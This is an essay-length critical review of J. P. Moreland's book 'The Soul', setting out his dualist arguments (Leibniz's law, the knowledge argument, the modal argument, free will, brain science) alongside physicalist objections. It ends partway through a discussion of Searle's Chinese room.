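# J. P. Moreland's "The Soul: How We Know It's Real and Why It Matters"

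## The book, its purpose and the terms of its argument

*The Soul: How We Know It's Real and Why It Matters* is a 208-page book by the American Christian philosopher J. P. Moreland, published by Moody Publishers of Chicago in early 2014. It addresses the mind-body problem, the question of how thoughts, pains and decisions relate to the brain and the rest of the body. The most common answer among philosophers today is physicalism, the view that a human being is wholly physical, so mental states are states of the brain or body. Writing for readers with no training in philosophy, Moreland defends the much older view that a person is an immaterial soul that has a body. He also argues that no finding of neuroscience can show otherwise.

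Moreland is Distinguished Professor of philosophy at Biola University's Talbot School of Theology. He studied physical chemistry, then theology, then philosophy, and wrote his doctorate at the University of Southern California under Dallas Willard, to whom he dedicated *The Soul* (2014). His earlier books on the subject include *Body and Soul* (2000), written with the ethicist Scott Rae, and *Consciousness and the Existence of God*, an academic work that argues from consciousness to theism. He has since written *The Substance of Consciousness* with Brandon Rickabaugh, a long academic defence of the position that *The Soul* presents briefly.

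Moreland wrote this primer late in his career. In the Evangelical Philosophical Society's interview *Distilling a Defense of The Soul* (2014), he said that after a number of technical pieces it was time for a book that "thoughtful laypersons" could follow. He especially wanted to reach young Christians entering or leaving college. Many laypeople, he said, think science has shown that we are our brains, and he wanted to correct them. He had already collected examples of this belief in a public lecture, *What Is the Soul and Is It Real?* (Moreland, 2012): a television commercial in which a chemical company called love a chemical reaction in the brain, and a newspaper article on people with exceptional memories that left the impression that memories just are brain activity. He also argues against Christian physicalism, the view of some Christian scholars that humans are wholly physical and that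 life after death depends on resurrection, not on a soul. He names Nancey Murphy and Joel Green, and thinks they read physicalism into the Bible.

Moreland believes it matters a great deal whether the soul exists. In an interview with Zaspel (2015), he said that without a soul there is no free will, no life after death and very little value in a human being. Only the point about free will becomes an argument for the soul later in the book. The other two explain why a reader might want the soul to be real, but don't give a reason to think it is.

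This outline of the book follows a reader's page-by-page notes on the Christian blog Thinking to Believe. Chapter 1, "A Toolbox for the Soul", introduces the vocabulary and a test of identity. In chapter 2, Moreland surveys the Hebrew words for soul and spirit and the New Testament passages on the dead, and concludes that the Bible teaches dualism. In chapter 3, the longest, he argues that consciousness is not physical and replies to philosophical and scientific objections. In chapter 4, he argues separately that the *owner* of consciousness is immaterial, then describes the soul's faculties and the souls of animals. Chapter 5 covers the afterlife: near-death reports, heaven, hell, and the fate of people who never heard the Christian message.

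### Substances, properties and events

Chapter 1 of *The Soul* (Moody Publishers) begins with three terms from metaphysics. One is *substance*, which means a particular thing, such as an acorn, an electron, a dog or an angel. A substance cannot be in two places at once, and it stays the same thing while its properties change, so an acorn that turns from green to red is still the same acorn. It is also basic, in that it has properties but nothing has it as a property. Moreland's example is a dog, Fido, who has brownness and a weight of twenty-five pounds, though nothing has Fido in that way. A substance unites parts, properties and capacities, including capacities not in use (Fido can bark even when he is silent), and it can make things happen.

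A *property* is something like redness, triangularity or painfulness. Moreland treats properties as universals, so the same redness can be in a flag, a coat and an apple at once. Properties never change. When a leaf turns from green to red, the leaf loses greenness and gains redness, but greenness does not become redness. Properties also belong to things, so it makes sense to ask what has a given property, but not what has a given substance.

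An *event* occurs when a substance gains or loses a property, or continues to have one for a time. Examples are this shirt being green now, a neuron firing, and someone having a thought. An event's property makes it the event it is, so nothing could be the event of this shirt being green now without involving green. If painfulness is not a physical property, then a pain is not a purely physical event.

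A reader who accepts these definitions has already granted that an experience needs an owner. Some philosophers reject this assumption. David Hume replaced the self with a bundle of fleeting perceptions, and the Buddhist Abhidharma tradition held that what we mistake for a self is a bundle of momentary events, some mental and some physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003, revised 2025) counts the Buddhist view as a form of dualism, though it includes no enduring soul. Moreland therefore needs an argument against such views as well as a definition, and he offers one in chapter 4, where he appeals to our awareness of being the same self from one moment to the next.

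### The physical and the mental

Moreland describes strict physicalism as the view that a person is a material substance with physical properties, in which only physical events occur. On this view, pain is the firing of certain nerve cells, which he calls C-fibers. He identifies three marks of physical properties. They are public, so any method one person can use to find a chair's weight is available to everyone else. Only things located or extended in space can have them. And a strictly material object with such properties does nothing for the sake of a goal. He adds that no description in a physics or chemistry textbook mentions consciousness, so carbon atoms would still be carbon atoms in a universe without minds.

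Mental properties and events, by contrast, are those to which their owner has privileged access. I know my own pain by introspection, and nobody else can know it that way. Moreland gives three sorts of example. The first is sensations, such as pains, itches and experiences of colour. Each has a felt quality, which is what it is like to be in that state, and philosophers call these qualities "qualia". The second is propositional attitudes, such as hopes, fears and beliefs, which take a "that" clause, as in hoping that it will rain. They introduce intentionality, a term that matters later in the book and means a thought's property of being about something, which may not exist. The third is acts of will, or "purposings". If I try to raise my arm, not knowing that someone has tied it down, the trying is the purposing, even though the arm doesn't move.

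A physicalist has reason to object that if physical properties are public by definition and mental ones are private by definition, then no mental property is physical, and the debate is over before anyone has produced evidence. The physicalist will say that a single brain state can be known in two ways, from outside with a scanner and from within by the person who has it, and that this need not mean there are two things to know. Moreland therefore has to rely more on his examples than on his definitions.

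The chart at the head of the chapter divides physicalism into two families. Identity theorists hold that a mental state is a brain state. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, so anything with the right organisation, including a computer, could have it.

### The varieties of dualism

Dualists hold that a human being is in some sense both physical and mental, but they disagree about what has the mental properties. On property dualism without a soul, which Moreland calls "mere property dualism", the brain has them, and they emerge from brain states much as wetness emerges when water molecules come together. When someone is in pain, the C-fiber firing and the hurt are two events, and the first may cause the second, but both occur in the brain. On substance dualism, the firing occurs in the brain and the hurt occurs in the soul, an immaterial thing that remains the same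 throughout a life. The soul and brain act on each other. While embodied, the soul may depend on a working brain or working eyes, but because it is distinct from both, it may be able to survive without them.

Chapter 1 only names the three forms of substance dualism. The notes on Thinking to Believe give the definitions from the start of chapter 4:

- **Cartesian dualism**, after René Descartes: the mind is a substance with the capacities for consciousness, and what connects it to its body is cause and effect.
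- **Thomistic substance dualism**, after Thomas Aquinas, and Moreland's own view: the soul is broader than the mind, because it also gives the body its life and form. He told the Evangelical Philosophical Society that "a body without a soul is a corpse, not a body".
- **Emergent dualism**: an immaterial self arises from the working of the brain and nervous system, then has causal powers of its own, and God sustains it after death.

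The name of the second is open to dispute. Aquinas wrote "I am not my soul", since he thought the soul was only part of a human being. According to Taliaferro, in *Mind and Consciousness*, most present-day theologians who follow Aquinas's account of matter and form refuse the label of substance dualist. Moreland keeps Aquinas's idea of what the soul does for the body but disagrees with him about what a person is, arguing in chapter 4 that I am a soul. Little of this affects the toolbox, because the substance dualism Moreland sets out in chapter 1, with a physical brain and a mental soul, is general enough for a follower of Descartes to accept.

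### Leibniz's law

Moreland's argument relies mainly on a principle about identity from the German philosopher G. W. Leibniz. If x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y, and vice versa. It follows that if something is true of x but not of y, then x and y are distinct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* calls this reversed form as indispensable to our grasp of the concept of identity as the law itself.

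Moreland's example is the question whether J. P. Moreland is Eileen Spiek's youngest son. If he is, both labels refer to one man, and whatever is true of J. P. Moreland is true of Eileen Spiek's youngest son. If J. P. Moreland is five feet eight and Eileen Spiek's youngest son is six feet tall, they are two different men, however much else they share. One difference is enough to prove this, but matching heights would not prove that they are the same man, since plenty of men are five feet eight.

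He then extends the test to what is merely possible. Suppose J. P. and Eileen's youngest son are both five feet eight, but J. P. could have been five feet nine while Eileen's youngest son was five feet ten. Nobody can be taller than himself, so that possibility is enough to show that they are two different men. This version matters a great deal to the book because one of the main arguments of chapter 4 starts from the claim that a person could exist without a body.

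This version of the test is also the one that most easily goes wrong, as Moreland's own example shows. Suppose he is Eileen Spiek's youngest son. She might have had another boy after him, and then he would not have been her youngest son. Yet it sounds absurd to say that her youngest son might not have been her youngest son. Something therefore seems possibly true of Moreland but not of Eileen Spiek's youngest son, and the test wrongly implies that they are two people. In the imagined case, the phrase "Eileen Spiek's youngest son" would have picked out someone else, but the man it actually picks out has the same possibilities whichever label we use for him. The Stanford entry gives a standard example of the same mistake from the days when astronomers counted nine planets. Nine is necessarily greater than seven, but the number of planets is not, even though that number was nine.

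Arguments from doubt and belief can mislead in a similar way. Descartes argued that he could doubt whether his body existed but not whether he himself did, and so he was not his body. The philosopher Paul Churchland answered with a parallel case, in which I am sure that Muhammad Ali was a famous heavyweight but unsure whether Cassius Clay was, though they were the same man. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism and Mind* records the dualist reply that a deceiving demon could fool me about Ali too, and only my own mind is beyond doubt. This does make the mind a special case, but my doubt about a thing is still not a feature of that thing. Any argument that applies Leibniz's law to the mind has to find a difference in the things themselves, and Moreland's later arguments should be held to that requirement.

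### From "not the brain" to "a soul"

Moreland's method is to apply Leibniz's law to physicalism. Physicalists say the mind is the brain, or that mental states are brain states. Moreland looks for at least one thing that is true, or possibly true, of the mind or its states but not of the brain or its states. If he finds one, he writes, "dualism is established".

This argument is too quick, as Moreland himself says in places. For one thing, Leibniz's law works only against people who assert an identity. In the first endnote to the chapter, Moreland allows for a "weak physicalism" on which mental properties may differ from physical ones so long as the physical ones necessitate them, meaning that nothing could match you physically and lack your mental life. Leibniz's law alone does not refute this view. He replies in a few lines that functionalism cannot account for the intrinsic nature of consciousness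 and intentionality, and that if there are genuine mental properties, we have strong intuitions that the brain could have existed without them. Much of the case against physicalism as philosophers now hold it rests on those intuitions.

Moreland also needs the premise that dualism is the only alternative to physicalism. He states it in passing, writing that physicalism would be false and dualism true, "taking dualism to be the only other option", and his chart shows only those two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two more: idealism, on which matter is fundamentally mental, and a kind of panpsychism on which the things physics describes are fundamentally mental, in part or in whole. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 51 percent accepted or leaned towards materialism (another name for physicalism), 22 percent dualism and 8 percent panpsychism; the question did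 not offer idealism. Both additional positions have Christian defenders, so Moreland cannot dismiss them as merely secular views. They don't weaken his case against physicalism, since idealists reject it too, but he has to rule them out before he can conclude that dualism is true. Panpsychists of this kind, in particular, will deny that physics fully describes what matter is.

Even if mental properties are not physical, it does not follow that there is a soul. A mere property dualist agrees that the felt quality of pain is not a physical property, but says that the brain has it. Moreland explained the distinction well in his 2012 lecture, with an example. One can learn all the differences between solid, liquid and gas and still not know whether the stuff in the beaker is water, alcohol or gasoline. Similarly, one can know what mental states are without knowing what has them. Yet readers can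 easily miss the distinction. A warm review on Thinking to Believe sums up the book as arguing that if mental properties are not physical then the mind is "an immaterial substance", which is the inference that a property dualist rejects.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that if we do not understand how a brain could produce meaning or private experience, we understand no better how a soul could, so adding a soul explains nothing. Dualists answer that some descriptions that fit a brain, such as having a certain weight, make no sense when applied to a mind. If they are right, the point bears on whatever has mental states and not just on the states themselves, though a property dualist can say that "mind" here is only a name for the brain's mental properties.

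Mere property dualism is the view Moreland most needs to refute, because its defenders accept nearly everything in his chapter 3. Frank Jackson, David Chalmers and Jaegwon Kim brought it back into mainstream philosophy late in the last century, and for some time many philosophers took it seriously but dismissed substance dualism. That ranking is now less secure, since Jackson has gone back to materialism and Chalmers has said that he prefers substance dualism to property dualism.

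## Arguments from introspection and thought experiment

Moreland applies Leibniz's law to conscious states in chapter 3 of *The Soul* and to the self that has them in chapter 4. In both chapters, he uses introspection or thought experiments to find the differences he needs.

### Thoughts, pains and brain events

According to the notes on Thinking to Believe, Moreland lists five features that conscious states have and physical states lack. Conscious states have intentionality and a felt quality, they are private to the person who has them, each belongs to someone (my pain is mine and not yours), and they have no location, size or parts.

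Moreland's best example of how thoughts lack a location comes from his 2012 lecture. When you think about the World Series, a scanner can pick out the event in your brain, which has a size and shape and is closer to one ear than the other. But he argues that it makes no sense to ask how big or heavy the thought is, and concludes that the thought and the brain event are different things.

A physicalist can reply that this only shows how we normally talk. People once thought it made no sense to say that a kettle's heat was the motion of tiny particles, but it is. "The thought" can also mean either what I think or my thinking it. What I think, that Detroit is three games down, has no size. But my thinking it began at a certain moment and stopped when the phone rang, and it isn't absurd to say that it happened in my head. I can't tell by introspection where it happened, but that doesn't show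 that it happened nowhere.

Moreland's arguments from privacy and ownership are not much stronger. He points out that researchers who see a sleeper's rapid eye movements must wake the sleeper to learn what the dream was. He concludes that they had access to the sleeper's brain but not to the sleeper's consciousness. A physicalist will say that the researchers and the sleeper know the same event in different ways. Ownership doesn't show that consciousness is immaterial either, because a person's digestion also belongs to that person and is physical.

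The last of these features, felt quality, is the hardest for a physicalist to explain. Moreland says there is something it is like to taste strawberry ice cream, but nothing it is like to be an electron, a neuron or a brain. Physicalists think there is something it is like to be a working brain, and that your current experience is an example. He needs an argument against them, and he uses one that Frank Jackson made famous.

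### The knowledge argument

Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows everything physical about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. In *The Soul* the scientist is blind, and in the 2012 lecture she is deaf. The lecture version goes like this:

1. Before Mary can hear, she knows all the physical facts about hearing.
2. When she first hears, she learns a new fact, namely what hearing is like.
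3. So that fact is not a physical fact.

Moreland told his audience that the most plausible objection is to the second step. On this view, Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way, which can easily seem like learning a new fact. Similarly, someone who has studied a city only on maps gains something by walking through it, but the streets are the same ones shown on the maps.

In the lecture, Moreland answered only that he thinks the scientist does gain new facts. He gives a better answer in chapter 1, where he says that a sensation's felt quality is part of its essence. Unlike a city, which we can separate from how it looks to someone walking through it, a pain can't be separated from how it feels, because a pain that didn't hurt would not be a pain. So someone who doesn't know what pain feels like is missing something about pain itself. This is a serious reply, though a physicalist can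 agree that pain essentially hurts and still hold that hurting is a brain process, one the scientist had already described in other words.

After the lecture, someone asked what would happen if Mary could reproduce in herself the brain patterns that go with seeing red. Moreland said she would then know about the patterns but not the sensation. A physicalist would say that having the right patterns in the right place *is* seeing red, so she would know what it was like. Moreland's answer assumes that the patterns and the sensation are distinct, which the argument was meant to prove. Jackson himself no longer accepts the argument.

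Rickabaugh and Moreland defend such arguments more carefully in their later academic book, *The Substance of Consciousness* (2023). They devote a chapter to the objection that introspection reveals only how we think about our experiences. They distinguish knowing truths about a pain from being acquainted with it, and argue that a critic who distrusts acquaintance this much ends up with an absurd scepticism about introspection.

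### Direct awareness of the self

Chapter 4 contains five arguments for the soul. Piippo (2015), in *J. P. Moreland*, a blog post, copied out their premises, which appear here in shortened form. Moreland adapted this one from the philosopher Stewart Goetz:

1. I am essentially a simple, indivisible, spiritual substance.
2. Any physical body is essentially divisible or complex.
3. So, by Leibniz's law, I am not a physical body.
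4. If I am not a physical body, I am a soul.
5. So I am a soul.

The first line of the argument already implies the last, since a simple spiritual substance is a soul. The argument therefore depends on whether introspection supports the first line. Moreland thinks it does. As you walk towards a chair, he argues, you are aware of being the one who has all your changing experiences of it. You are also aware of being present throughout your body without being any part of it.

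Published notes on the book disagree about whether Moreland calls the self extended in space. The Gospel Coalition has "spatially extended", while Thinking to Believe has "unextended", which is almost certainly right. *Body and Soul Part 2*, an article by Moreland that gives four of the same arguments, also calls the self unextended. He also told an audience in 2012 that he would not lose part of his soul if he lost an arm, because the soul is not an extended object.

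The obvious objection is that I may have parts I don't notice, just as I don't notice my neurons. Moreland grants in *The Modal Argument and a Rejoinder to Contingent Physicalism* (2023), a reply to the philosopher Trenton Merricks, that "an absence of awareness is not an awareness of absence". But he says we are also positively aware of being simple. He has little to offer a reader who, like Hume, looks inward and finds no such thing.

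Moreland also argues that persons don't come in percentages. If he burned 70 percent of his podium, 30 percent of a podium would be left, but a man who loses his arms and legs is still a whole person. In the lecture he extends this to patients who have lost much of their brains. However, the way we count persons doesn't show that they have no parts, since cars have parts and we still count a car without a door as one car, not nine-tenths of one.

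In *Closing Arguments*, a 2025 Mind Matters News podcast interview, Moreland said that dualism rests first on direct awareness and only then on argument. He thinks this explains why small children, and nearly everyone in history, have believed in something like a soul. In his reply to Merricks, he quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom, who calls us "natural Cartesians". But Bloom is not a dualist. Children may use different mental systems to think about people and objects, and so come to see minds and bodies as separate whether or not they are.

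### The first-person perspective and the unity of consciousness

1. If I were a physical object, a physical description of me in the third person would leave nothing out.
2. Every such description does leave something out.
3. So I am not physical.
4. If I am not physical, I must be a soul.
5. So I am a soul.

Moreland imagines reading a description of a body that is five feet eight, weighs 160 pounds and is thinking about lunch. He could still wonder whether he was that person, because the description leaves out the fact that "this is me". He never needs a description to identify himself, because he is directly aware of himself and calls that self "I".

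Maps have a similar gap. A perfect map of a town won't show me which spot is *here* unless someone has added an arrow, yet "here" is not an extra place the mapmaker missed. Perhaps "I" picks out an ordinary living body in the same way. Moreland answers in *Body and Soul Part 2* that "here" only means where I am, so "I" is the more basic word, and it refers to a self with which I am acquainted, which brings the argument back to direct awareness.

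The first line is also false if mere property dualism is true, because a brain with non-physical properties would be a physical object that no physical description could fully capture. Moreland replies that adding mental properties to the description doesn't help, since I could still wonder whether the person who has them is me. He is right, but this is the same gap as on the map, and it doesn't show what kind of thing I am.

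A related argument starts from the unity of consciousness. As Closer to Truth's *Moreland’s Christian Soul* summarises it, if separate parts of the brain each registered part of a scene, none of them would be aware of the whole, yet a person sees the whole visual field at once. Moreland sets this argument out at length in *The Blackwell Companion to Substance Dualism* (2018). Oldhoff (2019) notes in a review that the philosopher Tim Bayne follows with a rebuttal in the same volume. Rickabaugh and Moreland answer Bayne in their 2023 book and label his objection "explanatory failure".

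A soul without parts does not obviously explain the unity of experience either. We can imagine a partless soul that sees colours and hears sounds without experiencing them together. A physicalist can also deny that each region of the brain is aware of its own piece. Perhaps only the whole brain is aware of anything, just as the orchestra plays the symphony though no single violinist does. Moreland would point out that an orchestra doesn't hear the symphony. Physicalists do still need to explain why a brain differs in this respect, but dualists also need to explain how a soul unifies experience.

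### Possible disembodiment

The modal argument, so called because it concerns what is possible and necessary, goes back to Descartes. In Moreland's short version:

1. I could exist without my brain or body.
2. My brain and body could not exist without being physical.
3. So I am not my brain or body.
4. I am either a soul or a brain or body.
5. So I am a soul.

The argument doesn't depend on whether anyone ever leaves his body. Moreland illustrates this in the lecture by comparing powdered marble with salt. If one could dissolve in water and the other could not, they are different substances, even if neither ever gets wet.

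The first line needs the most support, and Moreland's evidence is that he can conceive of existing without a body. He asked his audience to suppose that every near-death report is false, and then asked whether they would agree that the reports *might* be true. Most people would, but "might" can mean either that we don't know otherwise or that things really could have been that way. Someone who knows no chemistry can reasonably say that water might contain no hydrogen, meaning that they don't know otherwise. But nothing without hydrogen could be water, even if it looked like water. Moreland says much the same about water later that evening. Similarly, if I am a living body, it may be impossible for me to exist without one, however easily I can picture it. Wagoner (2026), in *Physicalism And Conceivability*, thinks this is the physicalist's best reply to a similar argument.

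There is also an argument in the other direction. I can conceive of discovering that I am my brain. If that is a real possibility, then I *am* my brain, because a thing can't be identical to something in one possible situation and distinct from it in another. This conception and the conception of myself as distinct from my brain can't both be reliable.

Moreland admits that conceivability is fallible but calls it strong evidence. He says it is how a mother knows that her son could become president and how we know there are no square circles. Conceivability works well in these examples, where we already understand the things involved, but the dispute is about whether we understand well enough what a self is.

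Moreland's 2023 reply to Merricks sets this question aside and defends the second line. Merricks thinks that he is his body, but that his body could have been wholly immaterial. If so, he is a body in this world but could exist in a world without physical things. Moreland answers that nearly all philosophers find it obvious that a physical thing is essentially physical, so Merricks has the burden of proof. *The modal argument and Bailey's contingent physicalism* (Moreland 2022) discusses a case from Andrew Bailey in which God replaces a man's atoms one at a time with angels that do the same jobs, until the man is entirely immaterial. Moreland objects that Bailey assumes without argument that living things are built out of separable parts.

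Few physicalists dispute this, since few want to say that their brains could have been spirits. But most of them object to the first premise. *The Substance of Consciousness* defends it at greater length, drawing on George Bealer and Edmund Husserl to explain how we can learn through intuition what is possible.

### Free will

1. If I am a physical object, I do not have free will.
2. I do have free will.
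3. So I am not physical.
4. As before, I must be either physical or a soul.
5. So I am a soul.

Moreland understands free will in the libertarian sense. On this view, nothing that happens before a choice determines what a person will choose, and the person could have done otherwise. A person's reasons are the goals they act for, and they do not cause the action. A physical system, by contrast, such as a pot of water on a stove, behaves as the laws of physics and chemistry require.

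Compatibilists accept that we have free will but deny that it has to be like this. They say that I act freely when I act for my own reasons and nobody forces me, even if earlier events made my action inevitable. In the 2025 interview Moreland offered a case against such views. A scientist secretly puts a chip in his brain and types a command that gives him an irresistible desire to punch a passer-by. Surely he isn't responsible for the punch. Compatibilists can agree, because the desire bypassed his judgment and served someone else's plan. They would hold him responsible if he had acted on a desire that he had thought over and could have dropped for a good reason.

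Moreland also argues that we can't be obliged to do what we can't do. Nobody thinks a woman ought to jump to the top of a fifty-storey building to save a baby. But she would fail however much she wanted to succeed, whereas a man who breaks a promise could have kept it if he had wanted to. Moreland's side can reply that, if determinism is true, the man could not have wanted to, because events before his birth determined what he would want. Many people find that reply convincing, and it is a better argument for libertarian freedom than the chip or building example.

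Some interpretations of quantum physics allow events that nothing determines. Moreland doubts these interpretations, and adds that a random event in someone's brain would not be that person's action anyway. He thinks freedom requires agent causation, in which a person, as a substance, simply starts an action. He argues that a whole living organism could not do this if it were purely physical, because the behaviour of a large physical object depends on its smallest parts and the laws they follow. Some defenders of libertarian freedom disagree, and the 2023 book replies to several of them. On Moreland's view, having a soul is not enough for freedom, since he thinks that animals have souls but no free will.

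### Sameness over time

1. A physical object made of parts does not remain the same object if its parts change.
2. The parts of my body and brain change constantly.
3. So my body and brain do not remain the same objects.
4. I do remain the same.
5. So I am not my body or brain, and must be a soul.

Moreland argues that if pieces of his podium were replaced with frozen green Jell-O, the result would not be the original podium. But he thinks a person stays the same over time. He points out that we fear next week's dentist appointment because we will be the ones in the chair, and that someone finishing a song is aware of being the person who began it. A critic can answer that a successor who inherited all the singer's memories would feel just as sure of having begun the song. Some philosophers accept that being the same person consists only of continuity of memory and character, but most people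 believe that they last in a stricter sense.

The first line is harder to defend, and Moreland's own example of an acorn is a problem for it. In chapter 1, he says that an acorn that turns from green to red is still the same acorn. Only its properties change, not its parts, so he hasn't strictly contradicted himself. But a growing acorn also takes in water and sugar, and nobody thinks it becomes a new acorn each time. If it remains the same acorn, some physical objects survive a change of parts, and a human body may be one of them.

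In his reply to Bailey, Moreland answers that the rule against changing parts applies only to aggregates, whose parts are what they are independently of the whole, and not to living organisms. This exempts the acorn, but it also exempts the human body, which is a living organism too. To keep the argument, he has to say that an organism lasts because a soul unites it, and that without a soul the body is only an aggregate. He accepts this, and writes in *The Soul* that there is nothing in the body besides its parts and their relationships that could keep it the same.

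Peter van Inwagen and Eric Olson, who think that we are animals, disagree. They hold that an organism lasts as long as its biological life continues, even as its atoms change. Moreland rejects this because he thinks such an organism would still be only a changing collection of parts. The argument therefore persuades only readers who doubt that anything physical could make a living thing last, and such readers are already close to believing in souls.

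### How a soul could move a body

In chapter 3, Moreland responds to the question of how an immaterial soul can raise an arm or be hurt by a pinprick. He argues that we can know that one thing affects another without knowing how, as people did with magnets and gravity. He adds that the question may be misconceived, because asking how A causes B usually means asking for a mechanism between them, and there may be nothing between soul and body. In 2012 he said he expected nobody would ever find an answer, any more than we could say how God parted the Red Sea.

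This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that interaction is impossible merely because it is mysterious, since causal explanation has to stop somewhere. But the comparisons with magnets and gravity are generous to dualism. Newton could not explain how gravity worked, but he could say exactly how its strength varied with mass and distance, and dualists have no such law for souls. Oldhoff reports Ian Ravenscroft's related complaint that substance dualism is hardly a theory, because dualists merely assert that the mind reasons and perceives without explaining how. She replies that dualists are trying to explain something else, such as the reality and unity of consciousness.

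Rickabaugh and Moreland address the problem in two more precise forms. The first is energy conservation. If a soul makes a neuron fire that would not otherwise have fired, energy seems to have come from nowhere. Dualists commonly answer that the law holds for closed systems, and that a brain on which a soul acts is not closed. The second is pairing. When two guns go off and two men fall, the positions of the guns and the men help to show which shot killed whom. Souls outside space have no positions, so dualists need another way to explain why my decision moves my arm and not yours.

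Moreland has a response to the question of how a soul is paired with its body, because he thinks the soul is wholly present at every point of its body, as God is in space. But if I am present in my arm and in my head, it is less clear why my thoughts, which are states of me, should have no location, as he said of the thought about the World Series.

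## Brain science, computers and artificial minds

Moreland thinks brain scientists have not shown that the mind is the brain and never could. If they had, his arguments from introspection would count for little. In the last part of chapter 1 of *The Soul*, he calls the findings of neuroscience "largely irrelevant" to the debate.

### Correlation, dependence and identity

Moreland describes a memory experiment in which a researcher attaches electrodes to someone's scalp, takes a baseline reading and then presents a series of numbers, stopping now and then to ask which number came two places earlier. Electrical activity rises in certain regions while the person remembers, and the researcher concludes that memories are the same thing as that activity. Moreland replies that the experiment shows only that the two occur together. Sunlight may cause him to sneeze, but it isn't a sneeze. Even a perfect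 correlation would not prove that two things are identical. Every three-sided figure has three angles, but having three sides is a different property from having three angles.

A dualist can therefore accept everything neuroscientists discover about which brain events go with which experiences. Moreland names three dualist neuroscientists who did, including the Nobel laureate John Eccles. In the Mind Matters podcast interview *Foundations of the Soul* (2025), he makes the same point with mirror neurons, which some researchers link to empathy. If people with damaged mirror neurons can't feel empathy, physicalists will say that the neurons' firing is the feeling, while property dualists and substance dualists will say that it causes the feeling. All three theories explain the lack of empathy, so Moreland calls them "empirically equivalent". He recalls putting this to about 140 neuroscientists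 and biologists at the National Institutes of Health, and says that nobody objected.

Moreland is right that no scan can show that two things are identical, but the same is true of identities that everyone accepts. No experiment rules out that lightning is something invisible that accompanies every electrical discharge in a storm. Scientists say that lightning is the discharge because the extra thing would explain nothing more. Moreland grants in the same interview that simplicity and explanatory power have to decide between the three theories, and physicalism starts with the advantage on simplicity. His best answer is that a simpler theory is better only if it covers all the facts, and that physicalism leaves out how experiences feel. That may be so, but brain science is then relevant after all, because it supplies one side of what we have to weigh.

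The claim of equivalence is also too strong, because a theory can be consistent with a fact without predicting it. If physicalism is true, the mind can't change without some physical change. Substance dualism allows for this, but it would also have allowed people to reason well while their brains were inactive. Doctors find that the mind depends on the brain in great detail. Damage to one region can leave people able to see but unable to recognise faces, damage to another can change their character, and a general anaesthetic can stop experience altogether.

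In Biola University's *What Is a Person and Why It Matters*, a podcast interview about his 2023 book, Moreland compares the soul to a driver locked inside a car. If the steering breaks so that the car only turns right, the driver can't get around town properly, but that doesn't make him the car. The comparison suits blindness or paralysis but suits anaesthesia badly, because a driver whose car has broken down is still awake and can think about where he meant to go. Moreland himself says in the video interview *Neuroscience and the Soul* that if the brain shuts down, consciousness shuts down. He can hold that an embodied soul needs a brain even to think, but nobody would have predicted that from the idea of a soul alone.

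Moreland also doesn't consistently hold that observation can't favour either side. The review at the end of chapter 1 lists near-death experiences as "strong evidence" that the soul possesses consciousness, just above a statement that neither side can claim the authority of empirical data. In the Biola interview he makes both claims in a single answer. If a mind working without a brain would be evidence for dualism, then the fact that minds ordinarily don't work without brains must be at least slight evidence against it.

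He also cites the psychiatrist Jeffrey Schwartz, whose patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder practised telling themselves that they wouldn't die if they didn't wash their hands. Scans afterwards showed that their brains had changed, and Moreland concludes that the non-physical meaning of their thoughts caused the change. But physicalists think that talking to oneself is brain activity, so they would also expect it to change the brain.

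### Divided brains and missing brains

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga tested such patients by flashing a word to the left of where they were looking, so that only the right half of the brain received it. A patient would say he had seen nothing, yet use his left hand to pick out the object the word named. It looked as though the operation had left two centres of awareness in one head, which is a difficulty for anyone who believes the soul is indivisible.

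Moreland mentions these cases in his Mind Matters News interview but puts off discussing them. A dualist could say that one soul sees the word but can no longer report it in speech. But then the same person sees the word and sincerely denies seeing it, which makes it harder to trust introspection as much as Moreland does. Later work has helped the dualist somewhat. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could indicate, in speech or with either hand, whether something had appeared anywhere in view and where it was, although they couldn't compare objects on opposite sides. Researchers still disagree about whether the operation divides consciousness or only perception.

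In the same interview, Moreland says that people with "Dandy-Walkers syndrome" have about 10 percent of a brain or less, in a thin layer around a sack of fluid. He says they marry, hold jobs and can do 75 or 80 percent of what other people do, and that nobody would call them 10 percent of a person. He appears to have named the wrong condition. Dandy-Walker malformation mainly affects the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. His description fits severe hydrocephalus, in which fluid builds up in the brain's cavities and presses the tissue outwards against the skull.

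Some people with hydrocephalus do live much as he describes. In 2007 French doctors reported in *The Lancet* on a married civil servant with two children whose skull was mostly full of fluid and whose IQ was 75. But slow pressure squeezes brain tissue as well as destroying it, so a thin layer on a scan doesn't mean that nine-tenths of the brain is gone. Such cases are also unusual, and many people with severe hydrocephalus have serious disabilities. Cases like the civil servant's are good evidence that a brain can adapt to gradual damage, but that is a much weaker conclusion than the one Moreland's figure suggests.

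### Intentionality and functionalism

The book discusses computers mainly in connection with intentionality. According to a reader's published notes, Moreland argues in chapter 3 that no physical state is about anything. He reasons that a physical relation needs two real things, so a cup can't stand next to a table that doesn't exist, but a person can think about Zeus. Physicalists answer that a thought about Zeus need not be a relation to Zeus, any more than a painting of him is. Moreland could reply that a painting depicts Zeus only because people interpret it that way, while thoughts are about things without anyone interpreting them.

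Physicalists then have to explain how a brain state could be about something on its own. One proposal appeals to biological function. A state in a frog's brain is about flies because it evolved to guide the frog's tongue to them, and it misrepresents when the frog snaps at a pellet. This is a plausible start on explaining error, but it is still far from explaining how people can think about Greek gods.

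Functionalists define pain as the state that injury causes and that leads to wincing and a wish for it to stop. The view is attractive partly because creatures with very different brains seem able to feel pain, a point Moreland himself uses against the theory that pain is one type of brain state. He objects that functionalism leaves out how pain feels, and that we know our own pain by introspection, not by studying our behaviour. The first objection is more serious. A functionalist can answer the second by saying that awareness of pain is another of its effects.

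### The Chinese room

Moreland borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle to show that the right inputs and outputs are not enough for a mind. In *Minds, Brains and Programs*, Searle attacked "strong" AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. He distinguished it from "weak" AI, which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind.

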